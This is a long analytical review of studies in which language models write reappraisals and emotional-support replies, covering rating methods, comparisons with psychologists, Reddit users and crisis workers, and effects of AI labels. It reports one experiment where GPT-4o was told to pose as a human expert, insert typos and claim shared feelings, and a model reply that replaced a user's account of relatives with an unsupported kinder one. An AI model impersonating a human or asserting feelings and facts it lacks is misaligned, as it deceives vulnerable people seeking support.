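All four of the GPT-4 turbo replies that Zhan and colleagues print for this post treat the anxiety as progress or as a normal part of healing. That is comforting and may be true, but two years of worsening anxiety could also mean that the therapy isn't working. The models' replies suggested adjusting the treatment with the therapist, but none mentioned that the therapist might be a poor match. A psychology PhD student on the research team did, in a reply written for comparison that also gave the post's writer a reason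 to continue treatment. However, the student overreached by assuming that the writer saw no hope with their current therapist.

### The psychologists' scores

For the psychologists, the researchers selected 184 model replies to 22 of the 400 Reddit posts. They mixed in 20 replies by the PhD student, which were meant as examples of good practice, and 21 comments that had received the most upvotes on Reddit. The four raters came from the freelance site Upwork and had a master's degree or a doctorate in psychology. Two of them scored each reply on four criteria:

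- Alignment, from 1 to 10, is how well the reply follows the principles for the appraisal in question.
- Empathy, from 1 to 5, is how far it would make the writer feel cared for, understood and valued.
- Harmfulness is whether it suggests anything unethical or harmful.
- Factuality is whether it is consistent with the post (1 for yes, 0.5 for a minor error, 0 for no).

In the table, alignment is before the slash and empathy is after it. "Self-refine" means the model repeatedly revised its reply with no guidance except a request to do better.

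| Method | GPT-4 turbo | Llama-2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.88 / 3.31 | 6.25 / 3.88 | 4.36 / 2.86 |
| Self-refine | 2.69 / 2.56 | 4.31 / 2.88 | 4.14 / 2.64 |
| Appraisal step only, one appraisal at a time | 4.69 / 3.25 | 5.31 / 3.31 | 5.50 / 2.93 |
| Appraisal step only, successive revision | 5.06 / 4.06 | 5.62 / 3.88 | 5.64 / 2.57 |
| Principles, one appraisal at a time | 7.31 / 3.81 | 7.81 / 3.75 | 6.50 / 3.43 |
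| Principles, successive revision | 7.81 / 3.88 | 7.81 / 4.12 | 7.43 / 3.71 |
| Principles and appraisal step, one at a time | 7.12 / 3.50 | 7.69 / 3.81 | 6.71 / 2.79 |
| Principles and appraisal step, successive revision | 8.31 / 4.25 | 6.44 / 3.25 | 5.71 / 3.14 |

The student's replies averaged 5.79 for alignment and 3.79 for empathy, while the Reddit comments averaged 2.75 and 2.00. GPT-4 turbo's best version beat the student by 2.5 points on alignment and about half a point on empathy. When given the principles, the two small models also scored well above the student on alignment. Zhan and colleagues see this as favouring open models, which people can run on their own computers when privacy matters.

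They also conclude that stating the appraisal first improves replies, but the table only partly supports this. Once GPT-4 turbo had the principles, the extra step raised its alignment from 7.81 to 8.31 under successive revision, but slightly lowered it when the model handled one appraisal at a time. Under successive revision, the step lowered Llama-2's alignment by 1.37 points and Mistral's by 1.72. A small model may lose track over eighteen calls, or repeat an early mistake about the writer in every later version.

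Small samples make such differences uncertain. The 184 replies are divided among three models and eight methods, so each average in the table is based on about eight replies. The raters also often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45 for alignment and 0.40 for empathy. Large gaps, such as the one between 3.88 and 8.31, are still informative, but a gap of half a point could easily come from which replies and raters were sampled.

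### Following the principles and helping the writer

Alignment shows the biggest gains, and it is also the criterion that most favours the guided models. The psychologists scored each reply against the same principles that those models had received as instructions. Neither the Reddit users nor the models in the plain and self-refine conditions had seen these principles. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that alignment directly tests how well a model follows instructions, and they told the raters to judge conformity to the standards "rather than assessing the overall impression". A score of 8.31 against 2.75 therefore shows mainly that GPT-4 turbo can follow instructions and that Reddit users don't ordinarily write in the style the psychologists had in mind.

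When a rater asked how to score a reply that repeated the standards but ignored the post, the researchers answered that a good reply had to meet the standards in a way that suited the post. Alignment scores therefore depend on more than matching phrases. But the researchers also scored some examples themselves, used them to train the raters, and gave feedback as the work went on. This probably made the raters more consistent, and it also moved them towards the researchers' own idea of a good reply.

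Sometimes the appraisal hardly applied to the post. The paper includes a completed rating form about a parent deciding whether a day camp should tell other children about their son's Asperger's. The appraisal was responsibility, though the parent had expressed no guilt. The rater noticed this and still praised the reply because it "addressed the standards regardless and met the aim". Another post came from a man looking for a website that lists parents' groups. The reply gave him a seven-point plan, then advised him to appreciate his progress. A Reddit comment that only named a good website would have helped him more, but it could have scored close to zero for reappraisal.

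Empathy is a fairer measure than alignment, since the principles don't define it. The best guided version scored higher than the plain prompt by 0.94 points for GPT-4 turbo, 0.85 for Mistral and 0.24 for Llama-2. Guidance seems to have improved empathy too, but much less than it improved alignment.

The choice of baseline also makes guidance look better. The researchers tested statistical significance against self-refine, which scored lower than the plain prompt for all three models. Every prompt also asked for brevity, so repeated revision may have cut the replies down. The choice of baseline matters little for GPT-4 turbo and Mistral, because guidance also brought large gains over the plain prompt. For Llama-2, the gain in alignment is 3.5 points over self-refine but about 1.6 over the plain prompt. Unguided Llama-2 had already scored 6.25, more than the student, which fits poorly with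 the title's claim that models can offer reappraisal "if guided".

Readers may also have favored longer replies. Across all the posts, GPT-4 turbo's plain replies averaged 81 tokens (words or pieces of words), its self-refined replies 55, and its replies from the longest procedure 152. Reddit comments averaged 92. Length may explain part of GPT-4 turbo's lead over the comments and over its own unguided replies, but it can't explain its lead over the student, whose replies averaged 155 tokens. Llama-2's guided replies were far longer, at 240 to 335 tokens.

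Most model replies also used more common phrasing. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds the next word easier to predict. It was 9.1 for the comments, 5.9 for the student and about 4.3 for GPT-4 turbo's best version. Zhan and colleagues suggest that familiar, generic wording may partly explain why the models outscored the student. If so, some of the models' advantage came from smooth writing. (A smaller Llama-2 model did the measuring, so the even lower figures for Llama-2's own replies are less telling.)

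The human replies are also a weak basis for comparison. One student wrote all 20, so the result can't show how models compare with experienced therapists. A "top comment" needed only two upvotes, one of which Reddit gives every comment automatically. Researchers could test whether the models write better reappraisals than people do by giving several clinicians the same principles and having raters who have never seen the principles judge which replies are best.

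### What the raters called harmful or false

The psychologists judged the Reddit comments harmful 38.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the model replies, even though the researchers had already removed comments with offensive or harmful intent. About 21 comments received two ratings each, so the 38.6 per cent represents 16 or 17 judgements.

The raters counted both dangerous suggestions and omissions as harmful. One dangerous suggestion came from a Reddit user who described taking cannabidiol and coffee for anxiety. Another reply, to a 21-year-old who throws things when he loses at video games, assured him that anger is normal and recommended mindfulness and new hobbies. The rater called it harmful because it didn't suggest professional help. Models routinely recommend professional help, while people who share their own experience often don't think of it. The comments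 may well have been worse for the people who read them, but the figure doesn't mean that four in ten contained dangerous advice.

The models scored high on factuality, with a perfect average for GPT-4 turbo's best version, while the comments averaged 0.62. But this criterion only covers whether a reply fits the post. For example, the claim that more anxiety is a normal part of healing fits the therapy post but could still be false for the person who posted it.

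Some of the errors that the psychologists did find would matter a great deal to the person who wrote the post. One reply recommended professional help to someone in Munich who had already emailed several psychiatrists and got a single short appointment. Another was for someone whose relatives try to control their decisions and criticise choices that don't affect the relatives. The model suggested that the relatives might be acting from love and concern, which the writer was misreading as criticism. The psychologists classed this as an assumption with no basis in the post. It also shows how a reappraisal can steer the writer, by replacing their account of their family with a kinder one that the model had no evidence for. A trained reader can catch such a substitution if the post contradicts it, but only the writer can catch it if the post doesn't include the relevant facts.

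The people who wrote the posts did not read the replies, so the study does not test whether the reappraisals help them. Its empathy scores come from third parties, whereas researchers later collected recipients' ratings for GPT-4. Zhan and colleagues leave individual preferences, longer conversations and long-term effects to future work. They add that the posts and psychologists came from a mostly Western, English-speaking setting and that the problems were not clinical. Because no safeguard can rule out harmful messages, they want a person to check replies before anyone in distress sees them.

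### GPT-4 as a substitute for the psychologists

Psychologists' time is expensive, so the researchers also had GPT-4 score every reply by the same criteria. They compared its scores with the psychologists' on the replies both had rated.

| Criterion and measure | Two psychologists | GPT-4 and a psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Alignment, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.51 |
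| Empathy, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Empathy, rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness, Randolph's kappa | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Factuality, Randolph's kappa | 0.54 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 agreed with a psychologist about as well as the psychologists agreed with each other on rank correlation, which measures whether two raters put the replies in a similar order. Krippendorff's alpha also takes account of the actual scores, and GPT-4 did worse on it, especially for alignment. GPT-4 gave GPT-4 turbo's plain replies a much higher average for alignment (7.52) than the psychologists gave the smaller sample they read (3.88). Both gave the best guided version about the same score (8.32 and 8.31). The full procedure therefore improved alignment by less than one point on GPT-4's scores, compared with more than four on the psychologists' scores.

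GPT-4 also gave the plain replies and the student's almost the same rating (7.52 and 7.50), while the psychologists clearly preferred the student's. GPT-4 may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, though its tendency to score generously could alone produce the same result. It rated 30 per cent of the Reddit comments as harmful but none of the model replies, so it missed the few that had worried the psychologists. The prompt for empathy mistakenly gave 10 as the highest score on a scale from 1 to 5.

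Zhan and colleagues recommend GPT-4 for quick tests of new prompts. It looks adequate for judging roughly which of two prompts produces replies that follow the principles better, but its scores are a poor guide to how large the difference is or whether a reply is safe to send.

### Later work on principles and reasoning

Zhan's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems* (2026), presents RESORT alongside a follow-up study, published in 2025, that tested whether models could write the principles themselves. One model drafts principles for the particular post, and another scores them from 1 to 5 and explains what is wrong. The first model revises them until they score at least 4 or four rounds have passed. The two models then write and revise the reply in the same way. The researchers tried this with four newer models on 30 Reddit posts. GPT-4 did all the rating, so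 its limits as a rater matter here. The table again gives alignment, then empathy.

| Model | Plain prompt | Principles written by the model | Psychologists' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 / 4.50 | 8.00 / 4.73 | 8.67 / 4.80 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 7.77 / 4.43 | 8.17 / 4.77 | 8.53 / 4.20 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7.10 / 3.90 | 7.90 / 4.47 | 8.33 / 4.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 / 4.50 | 8.03 / 4.77 | 8.17 / 4.07 |

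For every model, the psychologists' principles produced higher alignment scores than the principles written by the models, by 0.14 to 0.67 points, although Zhan describes the two kinds as performing on a par. This lead is unsurprising, since alignment means agreement with the psychologists' principles. On empathy, the models' principles did better in three cases out of four. With Llama-3.1 and Mixtral, the psychologists' principles lowered empathy below the level of the plain prompt, so a reply can apparently get closer to the psychologists' standards and sound colder.

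The models also had some expert help, because the researchers had shown them one of the psychologists' sets of principles as an example. Without this example, only Llama-3 8B still did appreciably better than with the plain prompt, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse.

Another way to do without experts is to have the model reason more before it answers, much as the appraisal step does. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared two ways of doing this. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to reason at length. With other models, researchers can get a similar effect by prompting them to write out their steps, or by generating several answers and keeping the most common one. These prompting methods consistently beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 at recognising, generating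 and reframing unhelpful thoughts, even with the much older GPT-3.5. So a newer model trained to reason doesn't necessarily write better reframes. But Llama-2 and Mistral did worse with the appraisal step, which suggests that extra prompting doesn't always help either.

All these studies rate replies one at a time. In a later study of longer supportive conversations, also part of the dissertation, Zhan and colleagues sorted what supporters do into ten tactics, including validation, questioning and reappraisal. Models reused a tactic in their next reply 50 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for human supporters. A person who comes back with a new worry may therefore get much the same kind of reply as before, and a psychologist who sees only one of the replies could not notice this.

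## GPT-4 compared with trained human helpers

Zhan and colleagues compared their models with only one psychology student and a few Reddit comments. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with hundreds of people who had first received some training in reappraisal. Their four studies had 3,740 participants in total.

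| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained people and GPT-4 reappraised vignettes, and other people rated the replies | GPT-4 did better |
| 2 | Participants described their own situation, received a reappraisal in real time and rated it | GPT-4 did better |
| 3 | Offered people bonuses for better reappraisals | People took longer, but GPT-4's lead remained |
| 4 | Told participants that an AI wrote the reappraisals | Ratings of effectiveness fell, but GPT-4 stayed ahead |

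This order follows the fourth version of the preprint. In the second version, *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, the bonuses are Study 2, the label is Study 3 and the live exchanges are Study 4. The website of Anat Perry, one of the researchers, lists the fourth version as under review, and no journal appears to have published it yet.

The first version came out in April 2024 and covered only the vignettes and the bonuses, so those data were collected by the end of that month. It reports 601 writers and 1,744 raters. If the later versions count people the same way, the two added studies had about 1,400 participants in total.

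### The vignettes and what people made of them

The writers in Study 1 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and lived in the United States or Britain. Their training drew on the exercises from Wang and colleagues' pandemic experiment. GPT-4 also received training, presumably as instructions in its prompt.

The comparison used 18 situations, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 can outperform humans at reframing negative situations, study finds*. Six of them appear in *Data-driven classification of interpersonal reappraisals reveals eight distinct reappraisal strategies*, Herderich, Li and Goldenberg's later analysis of the human replies. Each describes a minor upset caused by someone else and how the narrator felt. One reads, "My roommate laughed at my first attempt at cooking. I feel incompetent." In the others, a mother-in-law criticises someone's hair at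 a family dinner, a boss makes a new worker clean the bathroom all week for knocking over some cans, a father keeps visiting his married child unannounced, a new friend turns down a thank-you gift, and a friend posts pictures of an outing that didn't include the narrator. Two of the six situations represent sadness, two anger and two anxiety.

About 100 people reappraised each of these vignettes. The raters scored the replies on seven-point scales. GPT-4 scored higher on effectiveness, empathy and novelty, and specificity did not differ significantly.

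The raters had just received the same training as the writers in what a good reappraisal does. They may therefore have favoured replies that followed the training, much as Zhan and colleagues' alignment scores favoured models that had seen the principles. Someone without the training might care more about whether a reply sounded like it came from a friend.

To find out how people reappraise, Herderich and colleagues split half the human replies from Studies 1 and 3 into 3,324 sentences and had a program group those with similar meanings. They showed people three sentences from one group and one from another, and kept only the groups in which people could usually spot the odd one out. The remaining groups represented eight techniques. The most common was to rethink another person's intentions, as in "It shows how much he loves you" about the intrusive father. Writers also pointed out that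 cooking takes practice, or that the boss may have had other pressures. About half the sentences fitted no group, so the eight techniques describe the more typical replies.

Many people had the same idea. For example, they often explained the father's visits by saying he was lonely. This could be one reason GPT-4 scored higher on novelty, since raters are unlikely to be surprised by an explanation most people think of first.

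The father's loneliness also shows a weakness of vignettes. Nothing in a two-sentence story can show that he isn't lonely, so a writer can invent a kind motive for him without risk of being wrong. Raters can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but there are no facts about his motive to check it against.

A handful of vignettes also covers only a few of the situations that upset people, however many raters score the replies. A developer known as ruggsea trained a small model to reappraise the same six vignettes and had another language model judge the results. The small model beat DeepSeek-R1, a far larger one, in 67 per cent of comparisons on those vignettes, but in only about 39 to 45 per cent on new situations. This test was informal, and GPT-4 had no such special training, so its lead over people is less likely to disappear on new situations, though the size of the lead could vary.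 The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* describes another comparison, in which models did better than people in situations involving anger or fear, but only equally well in those involving sadness.

### When the person in the situation does the rating

Li and colleagues' Study 2 removes some of these doubts. Participants described a negative situation of their own, and either another person or GPT-4 reappraised it in real time. The participants then rated the replies they received, and GPT-4 again did better.

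This is the most informative of the four results for people who might use such a tool. If GPT-4 had led in Study 1 only because the raters couldn't check the details it made up, it should have lost that lead here, because recipients can often check these details.

Study 2 differed from Study 1 in at least three ways, because it used real situations, had the recipients rate the replies and took place live. A live exchange may also put human writers at a disadvantage, because they have to think of something helpful while a stranger waits. Any difference in the size of GPT-4's lead between the studies could therefore have several causes. Asking outsiders to rate the same live replies would isolate the effect of being the recipient and identify replies that outsiders liked but recipients knew to be wrong.

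Recipients have a blind spot of their own. The woman whose friend posted the pictures knows that she wasn't invited, but she probably doesn't know why. If a reply suggests that the outing was a last-minute plan, she may have no better way of checking this than an outsider has, and she has more reason to want it to be true. Other people's intentions are hard for anyone to verify, and they are what human helpers most often reinterpreted. (Herderich and colleagues analysed only the human replies, so GPT-4 may rely on this technique more or less than people do.)

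A high rating from a recipient is good evidence that the reply did not contradict what they knew, but weaker evidence that it was true.

### Whether the gap comes from skill or effort

People who write for strangers on a paid website may not try very hard. To test whether this explained GPT-4's lead, Li and colleagues recruited 404 new writers for Study 3 and offered them bonuses for good reappraisals, ranging from nothing to 150 per cent of the standard payment. The writers produced 2,423 reappraisals of the six vignettes. The incentives made people spend more time writing, but the gap between them and GPT-4 did not shrink.

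The title of the preprint's first two versions attributed the gap to skill, "but not Effort". The experiment rules out the simplest objection, that the human writers were careless and would have caught up with proper pay, but it is harder to conclude from this that skill explains the gap.

Time is only a rough measure of effort. Someone who wants a bonus may reread a reply or fix its spelling without looking for a better interpretation. A bonus also gives people a reason to improve without showing them how. A writer who believes that "Your friend has other friends and that's okay" is a good reply may spend an extra two minutes just making it longer. Feedback on which replies had helped might have improved their writing more than money.

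A bonus may also be the wrong way to motivate helpers. People try to help a friend because they care how the friend feels, and this may lead them to imagine the situation in more detail. A bonus for cheering up the narrator of an invented story can't easily produce the same kind of effort, so Study 3 doesn't show whether people who cared about the recipient would have done better.

The researchers inferred "skill" by ruling out effort, so the term could cover several things. GPT-4 might be better at finding an interpretation that fits, write more fluently, or have a better sense of what supportive messages usually sound like. Only the first of these is specifically a skill at reappraisal.

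Each of the four conditions had about 100 writers, which should be enough to detect a large improvement but could miss a small one. The result that money "did not decrease" the gap is therefore compatible with a benefit too small to detect.

Researchers could test directly whether skill explains the gap by giving people weeks of practice with feedback, or by recruiting experienced therapists, and seeing whether the gap narrows. Herderich and colleagues sensibly take the incentive result as a reason to train people better, but the human writers had already had some training and still lagged behind. The fourth version of the preprint has a more neutral title, and its abstract draws a safer conclusion, reporting only that the bonuses increased the time spent without closing the gap.

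### Closeness, complexity and typical words

Li and colleagues also compared the language of the human and GPT-4 replies to see what might account for the ratings. One of the co-authors summarises the later analysis in *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*. The analysis covered how close each reply was in meaning to the vignette, how complex its language was, and which words were typical of GPT-4 or of people.

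Replies that were closer to the vignette got better ratings overall. But GPT-4's replies were no closer than the human ones, so closeness can't explain why GPT-4 did better. Consistent with this, the raters saw no significant difference in specificity between GPT-4's replies and the human ones.

The finding about closeness to the vignette has also changed. In the first version of *Skill but not Effort*, replies that stayed closer to the vignette were rated higher only when GPT-4 wrote them. People got higher ratings when they moved away from its details, and the researchers suggested that humans succeed by generalising. The later summary doesn't report this difference. Sharma and colleagues' experiment on the Mental Health America website is better evidence that closeness matters, because it deliberately varied how specific the replies were, while neither pattern in *Skill but not Effort*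 comes from an experiment that varied closeness.

GPT-4's language was more complex than people's, which makes complexity an initially more promising explanation, but complexity predicted the ratings only weakly, and only when the researchers analysed the human and GPT-4 replies together. Combining the two groups can produce a misleading correlation. If GPT-4's replies were rated higher only because they contained better ideas, complex replies would still score higher on average, because GPT-4's replies also happen to be more complex. Better evidence that complexity helps would be higher ratings for more complex replies within each group.

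The preferences of visitors to Mental Health America's website also make it seem unlikely that people in distress rated GPT-4 highly because it used difficult language.

The analysis of individual words comes closer to an explanation. GPT-4 used a more sophisticated vocabulary, and people who used the same words as GPT-4 received better ratings than people who didn't. The second finding compares humans with other humans, so it avoids the problem with complexity. The words might help by expressing a new interpretation clearly, or they might just be a sign of a good writer who would have received a high rating with plainer words too.

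An experiment could separate the effects of vocabulary and ideas by rewriting human replies in GPT-4's vocabulary and GPT-4's replies in plain words, without changing the ideas in either. GPT-4's advantage would be largely one of style if the ratings followed the vocabulary, and would have more to do with reappraisal if they followed the ideas. Until someone does this, the language analysis shows some ways the better replies differ from the worse ones, but not what made them better.

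### The AI label and the crisis workers

In Study 4, Li and colleagues told participants that an AI had written the reappraisals. This lowered effectiveness ratings, but participants still rated GPT-4's reappraisals as more effective than those by the human writers. GPT-4's advantage in the other studies therefore doesn't depend entirely on hiding who wrote them. This matters because a real service would have to tell its users that an AI wrote the text.

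*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) shows more clearly how much a label can lower ratings. The study used a preview version of GPT-4, with data collected between September 2023 and May 2024. The task was to write empathic replies to ten short first-person stories, five about good experiences and five about bad ones. The replies did not have to include a reappraisal.

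In the first two experiments, ten Prolific participants wrote replies to every story, and a panel of students and research assistants chose the five most compassionate writers. In the other two experiments, the human replies came from five volunteers at Distress Centres of Greater Toronto who were trained to answer calls from people in crisis. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each story, and the researchers used all of them.

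Raters saw one human and one GPT-4 reply to each story. They scored each reply for compassion from 1 to 5, based on whether it reflected the story's emotion, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal. They then chose the reply that addressed the story better. The last two columns give GPT-4's lead in compassion.

| Human writers | Raters | GPT-4 | Humans | Lead without labels | Lead with labels |
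|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected laypeople | 54 | 4.08 | 3.50 | 0.58 | not tested |
| Selected laypeople | 197 | 4.06 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis workers | 247 | 4.08 | 3.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis workers | 58 | 3.91 | 3.41 | not tested | 0.50 |

Labels showing who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's lead by more than half in both experiments that tested them directly. Raters preferred GPT-4's reply to the crisis worker's 74 per cent of the time without labels and 62 per cent with them. Because the labels identified both authors, raters may have marked GPT-4 down, marked the humans up for being human, or both. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones, which are less relevant to reappraisal.

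In the last experiment, raters also judged how far the replies conveyed understanding, validation and care. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, most clearly on care (3.24 against 2.69), and these scores explained part of its lead in compassion. Some of what counted towards these scores, such as paraphrasing the story, asking for more details and offering support, is easy to fit into one reply if the writer knows to include it all, whereas a crisis worker on the phone can spread it over half an hour.

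Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that the crisis workers' replies were no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople, which is a reason to be careful about the word "expert" in their paper's title. The researchers suggest that time pressure and fatigue may wear down professionals' empathy. A simpler explanation is that the task didn't need the workers' expertise. Crisis workers know how to keep a frightened caller talking and find out whether the caller is in danger, but they can't do either in a single written reply to a fictional person.

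There were also only five volunteers. The experiment with 247 raters gives a fairly precise estimate of how people judge these particular replies, but adding more raters wouldn't make the five volunteers more representative of crisis workers.

All the raters were third parties, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that recipients might judge differently. They describe an earlier experiment in which recipients generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt equally well heard by either when they knew who had replied. The third-party raters in the table still preferred GPT-4 when they knew who had written each reply. This contrast is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in many ways. Still, it makes sense that the label would matter more to recipients, since they may want someone to have cared enough to write to them, in addition to wanting a good reply.

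### Comparing GPT-4 with other kinds of human help

All these human writers were strangers who had a short description and could reply only once. Comparing GPT-4 with them is fair for someone who would otherwise post on a forum, but less so for someone who could call a friend or see a therapist.

Li and colleagues didn't test friends or therapists, so their results can't show that GPT-4 would do better than the people who normally provide support. A friend may know that the father in the vignette has been dropping in like this since his wife died, or that he has always been controlling, and a therapist can ask. Both can also notice when a reappraisal hasn't helped and try something else. The Decoder reports that the researchers thought humans might outperform GPT-4 in more complex situations.

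The psychologist Mark Thornton has a different objection to comparing a model with one person at a time. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, he compares the apparent superiority of AI empathy to the "wisdom of the crowd". When many people guess the weight of an ox, their average is often closer than most individual guesses because the errors cancel out. A language model learns from the writing of a huge number of people, so its reply may resemble what they would produce together. On this view, GPT-4's lead over a single stranger is mostly evidence of what people collectively know about comforting each other.

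It would be fairer to compare GPT-4 with the best of several human replies. Ovsyannikova and colleagues made a mild version of this comparison by keeping only the better half of their ten laypeople, and GPT-4 still did better. Li and colleagues' data would allow a tougher comparison, since Study 1 alone includes about 100 human replies to each vignette. Herderich and colleagues write that GPT-4's reappraisals were better than those of "the majority of humans", which suggests that some people did as well or better. Even if Thornton's explanation is right, GPT-4's replies would be no less useful, because someone who is upset usually can't ask a hundred people and pick the best answer.

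People also don't always choose the help they rate higher. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found this mismatch, using imagined situations first and then a study in which participants sought empathy for their own experiences. A review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes the same paradox and adds that people preferred human empathy even when they had to wait for it. The scales used to compare GPT-4 with human helpers cover only the reply, so they don't measure what makes people willing to wait.

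## Which ingredients raise the ratings

The high ratings for GPT-4's replies don't show which part people valued, so researchers have run experiments that add or remove one part and leave the rest unchanged. They have tested emotional validation, practical steps and questions about evidence. The results on validation seem to conflict.

### Validation for angry employees

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih asked 1,208 full-time US workers to describe a recent incident at work that had made them angry. Each worker then exchanged at least five rounds of messages about it with a partner, which was always GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the data are from that month or later.

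Some participants read that their partner was an AI chatbot trained as an expert in emotion regulation. Others read that it was Emily Carter, a human expert, and saw an invented LinkedIn profile with an AI-generated photograph. To keep up the pretence, the program waited 30 to 50 seconds before each reply, and the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write things like "um" and "IDK" and to make a typo in one out of five replies.

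Li and Shih instructed every version of the chatbot to reappraise the incident, borrowing part of the instructions from the GPT-4 study by Li and colleagues (a different Li). In half of the conditions, they also told GPT-4o to identify and acknowledge the person's emotion in each reply and to say that it shared the feeling. One of the sample sentences they gave it ends "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well", and another mentions "times I've felt the same way".

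That goes beyond validation in the usual sense. Telling Ines, the teacher with the angry email, that anyone would dread tomorrow treats her feeling as legitimate. Adding that you dread it too makes a claim about yourself, and a chatbot has no past complaints from parents to remember. The experiment tests these elements together, so acknowledgement alone might do better or worse.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the conversation had helped them regulate their anger. They also rated their anger and other emotions before and after it.

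| Partner | People | Rated success | Drop in anger | Drop in negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI", reappraisal only | 283 | 3.45 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| "AI", with validation | 302 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| "Human", reappraisal only | 316 | 4.03 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| "Human", with validation | 307 | 4.30 | 1.49 | 0.60 |

When people knew they were talking to an AI, validation raised rated success by 0.37 points (95% CI 0.07 to 0.67; d = 0.20), a small effect. Anger fell 0.26 points more with validation than without it (d = 0.18). Validation had no significant effect on negative emotion in general or on people's wish to continue the conversation. Positive emotion changed about equally in all four conditions.

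Anger fell in every condition, from 5.31 to 4.10 on average, but as in the website studies, no comparison group went without the reappraisal.

The validation was also less noticeable than Li and Shih intended. They asked participants whether their partner was "being neutral" or "validating and mirroring my emotions". Only 61.7 per cent of people in the validating conditions chose the second answer, against 50 per cent expected from guessing and 26.4 per cent in the other conditions. The manipulation therefore raised that share by about 35 percentage points compared with the other conditions.

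One reason may be that GPT-4o validates people without being told to. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggest that models have learned a template for empathy that people like, which includes validation and paraphrasing. If so, Li and Shih compared a lot of validation with some, and comparing it with none might produce a larger effect. But the check on whether people noticed validation also depends on their opinion of their conversation partner. People who found the conversation useful may have remembered it as warm, so the share who reported validation may partly measure how much they liked the conversation.

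### The gap between "AI" and "human"

The table also shows the AI label effect, the drop in ratings caused by labeling a reply as AI-written. Among replies without validation, those attributed to a human scored 0.58 points higher for success (d = 0.32) and reduced anger by 0.32 points more than those attributed to AI, though GPT-4o wrote both sets under the same reappraisal instructions.

Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which people received AI-generated replies labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, more than 6,000 people took part, and they felt better and perceived more empathy when they thought a human had replied. The "only" in that headline is too strong, because the AI label lowered ratings but didn't reduce them to nothing, and the workers who knew they were talking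 to an AI still reported less anger afterwards.

The effect doesn't always appear either. In *Emotional Support through AI* (Hu, 2026), 279 people vented to what they thought was either an AI or a human-assisted partner. AI again generated the replies in both cases. Stress and loneliness fell by comparable amounts in both groups. But with about 140 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference as small as the one Li and Shih found for anger (d = 0.22).

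Li and Shih conclude that validation narrows the gap between AI and human partners. They compare an AI that validates with a human who does not, and find a gap of 0.21 points, which is not statistically significant, versus 0.58 when neither validates. But human partners can validate too. When both do, the gap is 0.48 for success and 0.31 for anger, and the anger gap is almost exactly what it was when neither validated.

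Validation raised ratings under both labels, and the penalty for the AI label stayed about the same. Judging from the spread of the scores, the difference between 0.58 and 0.48 has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is too large to show whether the penalty narrowed slightly or not at all. Li and Shih did not predict that validation would help one label more than the other, and did not test for it. A company that adds validation to its chatbot can expect somewhat better ratings, but users will probably still prefer a person.

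The size of the label effect is uncertain for another reason. Li and Shih removed 87 people who had been told their partner was human and didn't believe it, about 12 per cent of those in the human-labelled conditions. They had no equivalent reason to remove anyone from the AI-labelled conditions. People who doubted that Emily Carter was human may have been suspicious by temperament, or may have received a clumsy, generic reply. Similar people remained in the AI-labelled conditions and could have lowered the average rating there.

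A rough calculation can assume that the 87 split evenly between the two human-labelled conditions. If they rated the conversation as people did when told it was with an AI, including them would reduce the gap without validation from 0.58 to about 0.51. If they all gave the lowest possible score, the gap would fall to about 0.21 and would no longer be statistically significant. The true gap is probably nearer 0.51, but the published one looks like an upper estimate.

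Li and Shih expected these exclusions and assigned 161 extra people to the human-labelled conditions alone, so these people had no chance of getting the AI label. Neither the exclusions nor the extra assignments affect the comparison between the two AI-labelled conditions, which is the cleanest in the study and the best evidence that validation had an effect.

Unlike the chatbot, "Emily Carter" also had a name, a face and a career as a consultant and researcher. The label "a person" alone might have had a smaller effect.

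### What the mediation analysis can explain

To find out why validation helped, Li and Shih used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through another variable and a part that doesn't:

$$c = ab + c'$$

If the other variable is how supported people felt, then c is the total effect of validation on rated success, a is its effect on felt support, b is how strongly felt support predicts success among people in the same condition, and c′ is the effect of validation that remains after accounting for felt support. The effect through felt support, ab, was 0.50 and c′ was −0.13, which add up to the total of 0.37. Felt support therefore accounts for 0.50/0.37, or about 136 per cent, of the total effect. The figure is above 100 because, among people who felt equally supported, the validating version scored slightly lower, though not significantly so.

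The analysis covered five perceptions of the partner. The table gives the share of each effect that passed through them.

| Perception of the partner | Validation's effect on success | Validation's effect on anger | AI label's effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 136% | 66% | 101% |
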